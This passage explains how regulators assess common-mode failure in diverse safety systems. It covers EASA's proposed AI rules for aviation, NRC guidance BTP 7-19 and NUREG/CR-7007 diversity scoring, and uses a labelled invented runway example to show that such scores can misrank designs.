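EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. It covers operations in which the human user may be far away or absent. If the camera and the radio guidance disagreed in such an operation, there might be no pilot to resolve the disagreement, so the aircraft would need an automatic response that is safe whichever system is wrong.

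EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the rules would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning in service. This ban would make joint failure rates easier to use, because a measured rate would stay valid until the developer released a new version or the operating conditions changed.

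These general rules do not replace the common mode assessment. To use the runway pair on a large aeroplane, a manufacturer would need learning assurance for the network and an account of what the network and the conventional guidance have in common.

### Diversity scores in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its staff guidance Branch Technical Position 7-19, asks applicants to consider what would happen if a hidden design defect disabled a digital protection system when the reactor needed it. An applicant can show that the plant would remain within acceptable limits or provide a different means of protection. The applicant can also argue that the defect needs no further consideration, for instance because the system already contains enough diversity or is simple enough to test thoroughly.

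With this method, engineers assume a failure and study its effects, so they do not have to predict the mistake that causes it. They still have to judge whether whatever disabled the first means of protection would also disable the second.

NUREG/CR-7007, prepared by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, provides a method for comparing diversity strategies. It distinguishes seven kinds of difference: design, manufacturer, processing equipment, function, development process, input signals and logic, which includes software. An assessor records which differences a pair of designs has, and a scoring tool combines them using weights based on expert judgement and how often earlier systems used each kind.

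A score of this kind makes assessments more consistent. It can show that a proposal lacks a kind of difference that most earlier designs had, and designers can use it to compare alternatives before they build anything. It cannot give a probability of joint failure, because its weights do not come from counts of joint failures. It also cannot show that the differences address the errors that matter for a particular pair.

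A simplified, invented score illustrates the problem. It gives a runway system one point for each difference between its two components. The first system scores four because its components have different manufacturers, processors, programming languages and development teams, but both use camera images. The second combines a camera with radio guidance, both developed by one manufacturer on the same type of processor, and scores two for different signals and different functions. In fog, both components of the first system fail, while the second still has its radio guidance. Giving more weight to differences in signals and functions could correct the ranking in this case, but a manufacturer worried about a defect in the shared processor would need to give more weight to differences in processors.

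Experiments can test whether a higher score predicts fewer shared failures. In tests by Gottschalk and colleagues, only separate training data noticeably lowered the failure correlation. Yet separate data would score only one point, while new initial weights and a different architecture would together score two.
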